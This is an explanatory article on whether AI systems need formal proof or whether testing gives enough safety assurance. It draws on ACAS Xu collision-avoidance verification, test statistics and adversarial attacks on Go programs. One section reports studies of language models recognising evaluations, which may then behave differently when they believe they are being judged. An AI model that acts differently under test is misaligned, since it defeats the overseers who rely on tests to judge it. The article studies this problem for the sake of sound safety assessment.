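# Verifying AI system properties by computation: what counts as adequate safety assurance

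## What it means to verify an AI system by computation

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property in every case the statement covers. With AI systems, a computer usually finds the proof, or at least checks it, because the calculation is far too long to do by hand. The method comes from software and hardware engineering. AI researchers apply it mostly to neural networks, the learned components at the core of most current AI systems, and mostly with safety-critical uses such as aircraft and cars in mind. A network that does well on average can still fail badly on an input nobody tested, and a proof is one way to rule that out.

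Proofs about programs go back at least to 1949, when Alan Turing proved a small factorial routine correct, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) recounts. They became a discipline in the late 1960s, and in 1969 Tony Hoare gave them the form they still have: a condition on the input, the program, and a condition on the output. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published an early verifier for neural networks in 2010. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an algorithm that handled networks with 300 internal nodes, when the dedicated tools of the day could manage only perhaps 10 to 20. Developers of such tools have competed yearly since 2020, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round.

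### The network as a fixed function

A trained neural network is a fixed function from one list of numbers to another. For example, the inputs might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the outputs might be scores for each thing the photograph could show. The network computes its outputs through layers of nodes. Each node multiplies every number from the previous layer by a constant, called a weight, adds the products and one more constant, and applies an activation function to the sum z. The activation function that matters most here is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without activation functions, the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum. The ReLU's bend at zero gives the network its flexibility but also makes verification hard.

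*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses an example network small enough to work through by hand. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The first node computes a = max(0, x₁ − x₂). Two more nodes compute b = max(0, −2a) and c = max(0, a), and the output is y = b + 2c. If x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, then a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 and y = 2.

A realistic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and the field's oldest benchmark. Its designers first wrote the rules into a very large lookup table, then trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in a thousandth of the space (Bak and Tran, 2022, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*). Each network takes in five measurements (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories: a weak or strong turn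 to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means do nothing. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU nodes and about 13,000 weights.

The code that runs such a network is a few lines long. It multiplies, adds, replaces negative results with zero and repeats, and with different weights the same lines would recognise handwritten digits. In ordinary software, a reviewer can look for the line that orders a turn when another aircraft comes within some distance, but this code has no such line. The network's behaviour depends on its 13,000 weights, which training adjusted together to fit the data, and no single weight represents a rule. Katz and colleagues conclude that reasoning by hand about large networks is impossible, which is why a program is needed to do it.

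### One input or a whole range

A test runs the system on one input and shows whether it behaves as required on that input. Suppose the toy network's output must stay above −1 whenever both inputs lie between 1 and 2. Running the network on 2 and 1 gives 2, which meets the requirement, but this checks only that pair, and each further test checks only one more.

Verification gives a single result that covers every input in the range. In the toy network, b and c cannot be negative because each is the output of a ReLU. The network's output adds them with positive weights, 1 and 2, so it cannot be negative either. This holds for every pair of inputs, including the infinitely many that nobody will run. Verifying a real network takes a long machine computation, but the result also covers the whole range. If the range contains few enough inputs, a program can instead run the network on each one.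 This method, exhaustive enumeration, counts as verification because it checks every input.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, says that testing and simulation give no formal guarantees, though they remain crucial in practice, and that verification gives such guarantees but scales badly. Verification also requires someone to specify a range of inputs, and the proof does not apply outside that range. The toy network's output never exceeds 2 when both inputs lie between 1 and 2, but inputs of 3 and 1 produce an output of 4.

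### The working vocabulary

A property, or specification, states precisely what a system must always or never do, and for which inputs or situations. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual form for a network f: for every input x, if x satisfies the precondition P, then the output f(x) satisfies the postcondition Q. For example, one ACAS Xu property is that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". To check this, an engineer has to turn "directly ahead" and "approaching" into intervals on the five measurements. Properties of this kind are always partial. One can prove that a particular bad thing never happens, but not that a network recognises cats correctly, because, as Albarghouthi points out, nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise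 a cat.

A verifier is a program that checks whether a property holds. Given a network, a property and a time limit, it returns one of three results: the property holds, the property fails, or no answer. One example is α,β-CROWN, which took first place in the 2026 competition.

When a property fails, the verifier should produce a counterexample, a specific input that violates the property. If someone claimed that the toy network's output never exceeds 1.5 on the stated range, the inputs 2 and 1 would be a counterexample, because the network outputs 2 for them. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, so a "fails" verdict is much easier to trust than a "holds" verdict.

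A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property to be true. A program that tested a million random inputs, found no failures and reported that the property holds would be unsound, because an untested input might fail. Many sound verifiers overestimate the range of outputs a network can produce. They compute bounds that are guaranteed to contain every possible output, and if everything within those bounds satisfies the property, the network does too.

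A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Overestimating a network's outputs can make a verifier incomplete. For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and its output is max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The output never exceeds 1, because one of the two terms is always zero. A verifier that bounds each term separately finds that each can reach 1 and adds these bounds to get 2, so it cannot prove that the output stays below 1.5 and returns "don't know". Even a complete verifier may take too long to be practical.

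The terms "soundness" and "completeness" cause some confusion in the literature. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network outputs, equates soundness with having no false positives, while the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) equates it with having no false negatives. The two definitions agree, because the first counts a certificate as a positive and the second counts an alarm as one. Soundness matters more than completeness for safety, because a wrong "holds" puts a system into service without the property it was meant to have, while a "don't know" means more work for the engineer. The competition's scoring also favors soundness, with 10 points for a correct verdict, none for no answer, and a loss of 150 for a wrong one.

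Even if a verification method is sound on paper, the program that carries it out may still have bugs or rounding errors. A proof certificate guards against this by recording the proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it without trusting the verifier that found it. For the toy network, the certificate could be a single line. The equation for the output can be rearranged as b + 2c − y = 0. If b and c are at least 0 and y is at most −1, the left side is at least 1, so an output of −1 or lower is impossible. The checker only has to redo that sum. Certificates for real networks contain many such sums, arranged in a tree of cases, but checking them is still much simpler than finding them. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) therefore proposes treating the checker as the code to trust.

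A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for ACAS Xu might combine proofs about the networks with flight tests and sensor data, and argue that together they justify flying a certain kind of drone in a certain airspace. A proof can be evidence in a safety case but cannot replace one.

### Four things a proof can be about

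Proofs about AI systems differ in their object, and reports of a "verified" system do not always make plain which object they mean.

The simplest thing to verify is the network alone. Katz and colleagues proved several properties for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, each of which constrains one output at a time. One property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close enough and on a collision course.

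Verification can also cover the closed loop, which is the network together with the machine it steers and the surroundings that respond to it, analysed over time. Bak and Tran tried to prove that the ACAS Xu networks keep aircraft from near mid-air collisions, which they defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation. They chose assumptions that favoured the system, with perfect sensors, advisories followed immediately and exactly, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. The proof failed because their program found collisions, usually within a minute. In one, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system ordered a turn that brought it back. Checking properties of single advisories cannot rule out such collisions, because they result from a whole sequence of advisories and from how the aircraft moves in between.

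The third object is the ordinary software around the network. In ACAS Xu, this software chooses which of the 45 networks to run, based on the previous advisory and the time left until vertical separation is lost, and converts positions into the distances and angles that the network expects. If this code contains a mistake, every proof about the networks still holds but is worthless as evidence that the whole system is safe. Even correct code can cause problems where it connects to the network. In another of Bak and Tran's collisions, the advisory flipped from weak left to strong right a few seconds before impact, when the angle to the intruder wrapped round from −180 to +180 degrees. The aircraft had hardly moved, but the network's input had jumped from one end of its scale to the other, which Bak and Tran regard as a strong candidate for the root cause.

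Cordeiro and colleagues describe three proofs needed to verify a program that contains a neural network. The first shows that the network has some property. The second shows that any network with this property, once wrapped in its conversion code, has a second property stated in real-world quantities. The third shows that any component with the second property makes the whole program behave as required. Most published work includes only the first proof.

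The last object of verification is the system's effects in the world. A proof about these effects requires a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, and holds only relative to that model. A closed-loop analysis already contains a small world model, which in Bak and Tran's case is the equations of motion for two aircraft. A world model is much harder to write when it must cover people and what counts as harm to them. *Science of Safe AI* gives the example of a robot that spills water, which is a nuisance in a laboratory but more serious in the home of a person who needs assistance, even if the robot moves identically in both places. The workshop's participants found safety even less well defined for chatbots and for systems that recommend medical treatment.

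A proof about one of these objects is not a proof about the next, because each step outward adds parts, and someone has to prove or otherwise justify the assumptions about those parts separately.

### Three questions for the judge

Anyone deciding whether a verification is good enough, such as an engineer, certifier or regulator, has to answer three questions.

A verification claim should state which system was checked, which property was proved and for what range of inputs. The proof usually establishes less than the headline suggests. For example, "verified collision avoidance" may mean only that one network never gives one particular advisory for inputs within certain intervals. That network may also differ slightly from the one deployed on the aircraft. Verifiers generally work on a copy translated into a standard file format and often treat its arithmetic as exact, whereas the deployed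 version rounds. Cordeiro and colleagues note that most publications assume the guarantee carries over to the deployed version.

Confidence that a proof is correct depends on the verifier that produced it and on whatever checked the verifier's work. Isac and colleagues warn that even state-of-the-art verifiers may contain bugs. A certificate that an independent program has checked is therefore better evidence that the proof is correct than the verifier's reputation is.

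No verifier can determine whether the property it proves is the one safety needs, because that requires comparing the property with a purpose that exists only in people's heads or in an informal document. Albarghouthi and others in the field hold that choosing the specification is harder than verifying it. ACAS Xu, a system meant to keep aircraft apart, supports their view. Katz and colleagues proved properties of it, and five years later Bak and Tran found collisions. The collisions do not contradict the proofs, because the proved properties concerned only single advisories.

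## Deciding whether testing could be enough

Testing usually takes less effort than proof, so the first question is whether tests could provide the assurance wanted. A few lines of arithmetic are often enough to answer this.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a system passes n trials without a failure. Let p be its probability of failing in any one trial. If the trials are independent and p stays the same throughout, the probability of passing all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make a clean record unlikely, and statisticians conventionally rule out any p that would have given the record less than a 5% chance. The largest p left standing satisfies

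(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 failure-free trials, for example, one can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 100 trials. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The same formula implies that showing a failure rate is below p takes about 3/p trials if none fails. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs over 50% more trials to support the same claim. The formula holds only if the trials resemble the situations the system will meet in use and someone notices every failure.

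### Failures too rare to observe

The requirement most often quoted for critical equipment in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. Demonstrating this rate by testing takes 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours under the 3/n rule, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

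Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the equivalent calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show it is no worse. The table extends the calculation to more common accidents, using Kalra and Paddock's figures for human drivers, and to the aviation requirement. The last column assumes 100 copies running day and night, with the cars averaging 25 miles per hour.

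| Event | Rate to beat | Failure-free running needed | Time with 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported car crash | 190 per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles | 26 days |
| Reported injury | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 65 days |
| Road death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure | 1 per 10⁹ hours | 3 × 10⁹ hours | 3,400 years |

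So a developer can test for crashes and injuries before release, but can hardly test for deaths. Measuring the death rate takes even more driving than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the same 100 cars.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways around this arithmetic and found none. One candidate was the reliability growth model, in which engineers test a program, fix each bug as it appears, and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bugs. Extrapolating that trend, Butler and Finelli calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met an aviation-grade target, and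 that the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Testing finds the common bugs first, so the remaining ones take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a command and control system, where total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

The other candidate was redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the majority answer wins. The system then fails only when two versions fail together. If the versions were independent and each failed once in a million inputs, this would happen about three times in a trillion. However, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli recount, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions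 failed independently. Some inputs are hard, and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Networks trained on the same data seem at least as likely to share mistakes. Testers also cannot confirm independence at the level required, because joint failures would be as rare as the system failures that already take too long to observe.

A bound on the failure rate is also not quite what an operator wants to know, which is how long the system will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini answered that with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence. Let λ be the unknown number of failures per hour, and start by treating every value of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the updated probability density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). For a given λ, the chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the updated density gives

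P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of running for another million hours is about one in a thousand. To have a 95% chance of running for the next t hours without failing, a system needs 19t failure-free hours already.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that their starting assumption of complete ignorance is unrealistic, but a more favourable one does not make the test sufficient. In their example, an observer who wants to conclude after 1,000 failure-free hours that the system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours must have put that chance at 46% before the test began. Nearly all of the final confidence was there before the test, and the observer needs a good reason for it.

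Repairs make the problem worse because a fix can introduce a new fault, and only another long test run will show that it did not. This is a serious problem for neural networks because retraining can change every weight at once, so failure-free tests from before retraining may be weak evidence of how the network will behave afterwards.

### Trials that are dangerous or happen only once

Some failures would be common enough to observe in a trial, but the trial would be too dangerous to run. For example, no operator would deliberately create the situations that a reactor's emergency shut-down system exists to handle. Road tests of self-driving cars have a milder version of this problem. A trained driver sits ready to take over, which makes the test safer but changes what it measures. When the driver intervenes, engineers have to work out afterwards whether the car would have crashed.

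Other systems get only one trial. The approximation 3/n does not hold at n = 1, but the exact equation gives 1 − p = 0.05, so one success rules out only failure rates above 95%.

Developers in this position tend to appeal to their track record with earlier systems. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next attempt still has a one-in-twelve chance of failure. Even this assumes that the new system resembles the old ones in the ways that matter, and they knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

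### Inputs chosen by an opponent

A failure rate is an average over the inputs a system ordinarily receives. If an opponent can find one input that causes a failure and supply it at will, a failure that would otherwise occur once in a billion trials can occur every time.

The clearest demonstration comes from KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far above human level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it, and that program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The second program does not play Go well, but it sets up positions in which KataGo blunders. The most reliable method exploits KataGo's tendency to misevaluate groups of stones that form a ring, which amateur players easily learn to handle. A record of ordinary games against strong players would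 not have predicted this weakness. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

Fixing a weakness and testing again can still leave a system open to new attacks. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three defences: adding positions from the attack to KataGo's training, which its developer had already done; putting KataGo through nine rounds of attack and retraining; and building a Go program on a different network architecture. New attacks beat all three. The nine-round version lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had trained against, so it would have passed any test made up of them. An adversary trained from an early starting point, with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defender, then beat it in 81% of games.

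Retraining with the developer's added positions and retraining over nine rounds both stopped the original attack, and the nine-round version was harder to beat when it searched further ahead before each move. The attackers also had generous access, since they could run KataGo's network on any position. Even so, Go should have been an easy case, with superhuman players and a short list of legal moves. A developer whose system faces fraudsters or hackers should not expect to do better by patching known attacks. Proof has an advantage here, because a property proved for every input in a range holds no matter who picks the input.

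### Systems that recognise a test

Tests predict a system's behaviour in use only if it behaves the same way during testing. Ordinary software can seldom distinguish testing from use, but large language models increasingly can.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability, known as evaluation awareness, in 12 models. It collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and each model judged which was which by answering a few yes-or-no questions. The main measure is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen evaluation a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall. The trend matters more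 than the individual scores because these models already have successors.

These figures show that models can tell tests from real use when asked. They do not show how often models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer, which Li and colleagues did not study because methods for measuring it are still immature. Li and colleagues also chose the questions that worked best for each model. Some of the measured ability may come from incidental clues, since the identity of the model that wrote a record of real use accounted for 11% of the variation in scores on such records.

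There is separate evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals associated with this awareness and saw safety-relevant behaviour change. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which its model Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. A model may behave well in a test because it expects to be judged, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

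This is a worse problem for the 3/n rule than rare failures are, because running more trials does not help. A million tests without a failure put a tight bound on the failure rate in tests, but not on the rate in use. A proof about the network as a fixed function would avoid the problem if it covered the inputs that arrive in real use, but the verifiers described so far cannot handle models this large.

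### How far testing can stretch

Testing is still useful because it finds faults with little effort. Several respectable methods can also draw stronger conclusions from the same number of tests, but each requires an assumption.

The simplest way to make testing sufficient is to require less reliability from the system. According to Littlewood and Strigini, guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability required. Relying on these mechanisms assumes that they do not fail in the same situations as the software. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible in a laboratory. Limiting the hours of use also reduces the testing needed. A robot used for a 100-hour job needs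 1,900 failure-free hours of testing for a 95% chance of finishing without a failure.

Staged deployment starts with a few copies and adds more as the operating record grows. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, treat this as accepting small early risks in exchange for larger safety gains later. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their own earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that some systems might start out under looser requirements, provided everyone recognises this as a political decision about acceptable risk. However, staging does not make a failure less likely. Under the even-odds formula, a system with 1,000 clean hours has one chance in a thousand of reaching a million hours in total without failing, whether its fleet grows slowly or all at once. Staging can ensure that few copies are running when the failure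 comes, and give engineers a chance to respond. This helps a great deal if the failure is survivable and someone notices it, but very little if the first failure is catastrophic.

Accelerated testing runs trials faster than they would occur in service. Butler and Finelli found that this works for systems that receive inputs infrequently. Suppose a computer takes a tenth of a second to test one input, and the target is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over ten hours. If the system receives one input a day in service, the test takes about 16 months. If it receives ten inputs a second, which is typical of flight control, the test takes over a million years. Another kind of acceleration is testing under exaggerated stress, which suits bridges because one that holds twice its rated load will also hold the rated load. This suits software less well, since a program that handles one input correctly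 may fail on a nearly identical one.

Simulation has gained the most from cheap computing. Ten thousand simulated cars could cover 275 million miles in about 46 days. They would establish a death rate inside the simulator, which matches the real one only as far as the simulated roads and pedestrians match real ones. A program must also judge whether each of those millions of outcomes was acceptable, and that program can be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini argue that, in general, as faster testing stops the number of trials from being the limit, doubts about the test equipment become the limit instead. They also deny ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, though some readers had assumed they did. The limit depends on the system and on what its developer can afford.

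### When proof is worth its cost

A workable rule follows from all this.

1. Decide on the highest failure rate p that would be acceptable in use, and divide 3 by it. If that many trials are affordable and safe to repeat, if nobody hostile will choose the inputs, and if the system cannot tell a trial from the real thing, test it. A proof would add little for its price.
2. If only the number of trials is the obstacle, look for a cheaper way to relax p, such as an independent backup, fewer hours of use, or a small first deployment whose failures would be survivable.
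3. If that does not work, or if one of the other conditions fails, proof is worth paying for when two things hold: someone can state the harm as a precise property over a definite range of inputs, and the system is small or simple enough for a verifier to handle.
4. If neither testing nor proof will do, the choice is between restricting the system, knowingly accepting the unproven risk, and not deploying it.

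The third step needs to be taken while the system is being designed. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only for systems designed with it in mind, so a team that waits until the system is finished may be unable to use it. The ACAS Xu networks meet both conditions in the third step, while a general-purpose chatbot meets neither. The chatbot may also recognise the tests that would have to replace a proof.

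## Choosing the property to prove

A verifier needs a formula, but safety requirements start out as wishes, such as "the drone should not hit anything". To turn a wish into a formula, an engineer decides which situations matter, decides what the system should do in them, and puts numbers on both. In set notation, the result usually has the form

for all x in X, f(x) is in Y,

where X contains the inputs that meet the precondition and Y the outputs that meet the postcondition. The wish can lose something at each step. X may leave out situations in which the harm occurs, and Y may include outputs that cause it. The wish may also concern something that appears in neither x nor f(x), such as where the drone will be a minute from now.

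### Forms a property can take

For an image classifier, even X is hard to write down. Most possible arrangements of pixels are noise that no camera will produce, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that there is usually no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will really meet. The common substitute is a small region around each known example. This leads to local robustness, the property that the classifier's answer stays the same for every input within a distance ε of a given input x₀:

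for all x, if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then class(x) = class(x₀).

Under the usual measure of distance, each number in x may differ from its counterpart in x₀ by at most ε. One network in the 2026 competition classifies small photographs, with ε set so that each pixel's brightness can shift by up to 2 steps out of 255. Ladner and colleagues report that the network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and that a verifier could also prove robustness for 66.0%.

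A limit on pixel changes is a poor proxy for "looks the same to a person", because a shadow or a slight rotation can change many pixels by far more than 2 steps. One benchmark in the competition therefore specifies camera movements, but they are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The formula also requires only a constant answer, so a network passes if it mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit throughout the region. The formula cannot hold for every x₀, because any classifier that gives more than one answer must switch between them somewhere. Katz and colleagues defined a global version that limits how much the output scores can change, but could prove it only for small networks.

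Monotonicity requires the output to move in the same direction as the input:

for all x and x′, if x ≤ x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

The aerospace company Collins contributed a benchmark in which networks estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor readings. An engineer might require that the estimate never increase when the readings show more wear. The benchmark checks this property, called monotonicity, only near chosen readings, for shifts of 5% to 20%. Because the property compares two runs of one network, the competition's specification format could not express it directly until a new version appeared in 2026.

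An input–output rule gives an interval for each input and a condition on the output:

for all x, if l ≤ x ≤ u, then f(x) is in Y.

In the Collins benchmark, such rules require the estimated life to fall within an expected range when the sensor readings fall within certain ranges. The ACAS Xu properties also have this form.

Invariants describe behaviour over time. Let F(s) be the state that follows state s after one step, with the network in control. A set S is an invariant that guarantees safety if

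every starting state is in S, no state in S is unsafe, and for all s in S, F(s) is in S.

A system that starts in S can then never leave it. The competition includes nine control tasks of this kind, with two to six state variables each. For each task, a second network defines S, and the verifier must check the conditions over the whole bounded state space. The guarantee depends on F being accurate. In a related benchmark on the stability of a quadrotor drone, a small neural network trained to imitate flight in two dimensions represents the drone's motion.

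### One ACAS Xu property in numbers

ACAS Xu shows how much the choice of numbers matters. In each of its 45 networks, the advisory with the lowest score wins. Katz and colleagues published ten properties of these networks. The third, already mentioned, forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Its formal version covers these inputs:

| Input | Range | Meaning |
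|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | |
| Angle to intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | within 3.4° of straight ahead |
| Intruder's relative heading | at least 3.10 radians | within 2.4° of head-on |
| Drone's speed | at least 980 feet per second | |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second | |

The set Y contains every list of scores in which "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved the property for 42 networks using Reluplex, the solver that the next section explains. They left out the three networks used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft would stay vertically separated for about a minute or more.

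The numerical range covers much less than the sentence describing the property. Headings run from −π to π, so an intruder slightly to one side of head-on has a heading just below π, and one slightly to the other side has a heading just above −π. The range includes only the first group. Because a network may treat mirror-image encounters differently, the proof leaves half of the nearly head-on encounters unchecked.

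The speeds cause a more serious problem, because the aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more and cover 1,800 feet in less than a second. The system gives one advisory per second, and its strongest turn would move the drone only about 20 feet sideways in the time left. If the two aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet, which counts as a near mid-air collision, whatever the network advises. The fifth property, which calls for a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left, applies at distances of 250 to 400 feet with no vertical separation, when the near mid-air collision has already begun.

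Katz and colleagues wanted to show that the networks did not advise unnecessary turns or give stray advisories inside regions where the advisory should be uniform. They left proving that the system avoids collisions to future work. Julian and Kochenderfer, who helped design the neural-network version of ACAS Xu, call such properties "only sanity checks" in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019).

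A property can also demand too much. The second property requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may repeat a turn advisory even when the intruder is far away. The eighth property also failed, but there the network was at fault because its output differed from the lookup table it was supposed to reproduce, and the designers planned to retrain it. A counterexample shows that the network violates the property, but someone who knows what the system is for has to decide which one to change.

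### Following an encounter forwards

Deriving Y from the physics of flight can make input–output rules more relevant. An advisory is "safeable" if later advisories can still keep the aircraft apart. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) describes a network built so that it cannot give an unsafeable advisory, and reports that this did not reduce accuracy in its aircraft example.

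Julian and Kochenderfer instead analysed the closed loop. Some of the real systems were not public, so they built two open-source imitations: VerticalCAS, which orders climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS, which orders turns. Their method divides all possible encounters into small cells and works forwards in time.

1. For each cell, a verifier lists every advisory that the network might give somewhere inside it.
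2. The analysis marks as reachable every cell in which an encounter can begin.
3. For each reachable cell and each advisory on its list, the equations of motion give a region that contains every position the aircraft could occupy one second later. Every cell that overlaps this region is reachable at the next step.
4. The third step repeats until a reachable cell contains a near mid-air collision or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

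If the set stops changing and contains no collision, it is an invariant, and the aircraft stay apart indefinitely. The method overestimates what can happen, because it assumes that any advisory on a cell's list could come at any point in the cell. A "safe" result is therefore sound, but the method may return "unsafe" only because the cells were too large.

For HorizontalCAS, the analysis used 74.1 million cells and 14.8 billion queries to the verifier, which took 227 processor-hours. The set of reachable cells stopped changing 115 seconds after vertical separation was lost, and the aircraft never came closer than 1,046 feet, about twice the required distance. VerticalCAS needed only 653,600 cells and 5.5 processor-hours. Its proof still held when the drone's vertical acceleration could differ from the expected value by 5 feet per second squared, but failed at 6.

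These guarantees rest on narrow assumptions. In HorizontalCAS, the drone flew at exactly 200 feet per second and the intruder at exactly 185. The intruder never turned, and the drone turned only when instructed. Allowing small deviations in the turn rates broke the proof. Julian and Kochenderfer then retrained the networks to call for turns more readily. The retrained networks tolerated deviations of 0.2 degrees per second but issued alerts more often. Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety when position measurements could be off by up to 5%, or in initial studies with both aircraft at the same speed.

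Collisions became reachable in VerticalCAS when pilots were allowed three seconds to respond. Suppose the system advises a descent while the pilot is still following earlier advice to climb. The drone passes above the intruder, so the system reverses its advice, and the pilot again responds too late. The proof succeeded after Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule against reversing the advice more than once.

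Any collision-avoidance property has to assume something about how the other aircraft flies. An intruder that can manoeuvre at least as well as the drone can chase it until they collide, so no system could guarantee that the drone never collides with any intruder. We can only prove that the drone never collides with an intruder that flies as assumed, and someone has to judge whether real intruders fly that way.

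### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran studied the original ACAS Xu networks over the full range of speeds. They first modified the system to round positions, speeds and headings to a grid before each decision, which they call quantisation. The rounded system has finitely many possible inputs, so checking every input works for a network of any size or design, provided it has few inputs.

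They then divided all possible near mid-air collisions into 1,267,200 groups, using steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. For each group, the program calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the advisory then in force. It runs the networks on the grid points in that region and discards the points where the networks would have given a different advisory. It then repeats the calculation from the remaining points, going back one second at a time.

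If nothing remains, no encounter can lead to that group of collisions. If the program traces the collisions back to a separation of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found an encounter that starts safely and ends in a collision. It replays this encounter on the original system without rounding. If the original system avoids the collision, the program makes the grid finer and tries again.

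After their first attempt produced the collisions already described, Bak and Tran looked for conditions under which the system was safe. They restricted the drone to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and proved the rounded system safe by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. They found a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second, just below that range.

The proof applies only to the rounded system, so a manufacturer who wanted to rely on it would have to build the rounding into the product. The proof also checks for collisions only at whole seconds. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, between checks. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to cover the moments between whole seconds.

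For comparison, they also analysed the ACAS Xu networks at the two fixed speeds used for HorizontalCAS. The backward method took 61 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or about 2 processor-hours, compared with 227 processor-hours for the forward method. However, the forward method covers every point in each cell, while the backward method runs the network only on grid points.

Random simulation would have missed most of the dangerous speeds. In 150 million simulated encounters in which the aircraft were losing vertical separation, Bak and Tran found only about seven collisions, none with the drone flying faster than 343 feet per second. Designers usually use simulation to compare the number of near mid-air collisions with and without the system. A system can reduce that number and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as when ACAS Xu turned a drone back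 into an intruder's path. An engineer therefore has to choose whether to require fewer collisions overall or no collisions caused by the system.

### Wishes without a formula

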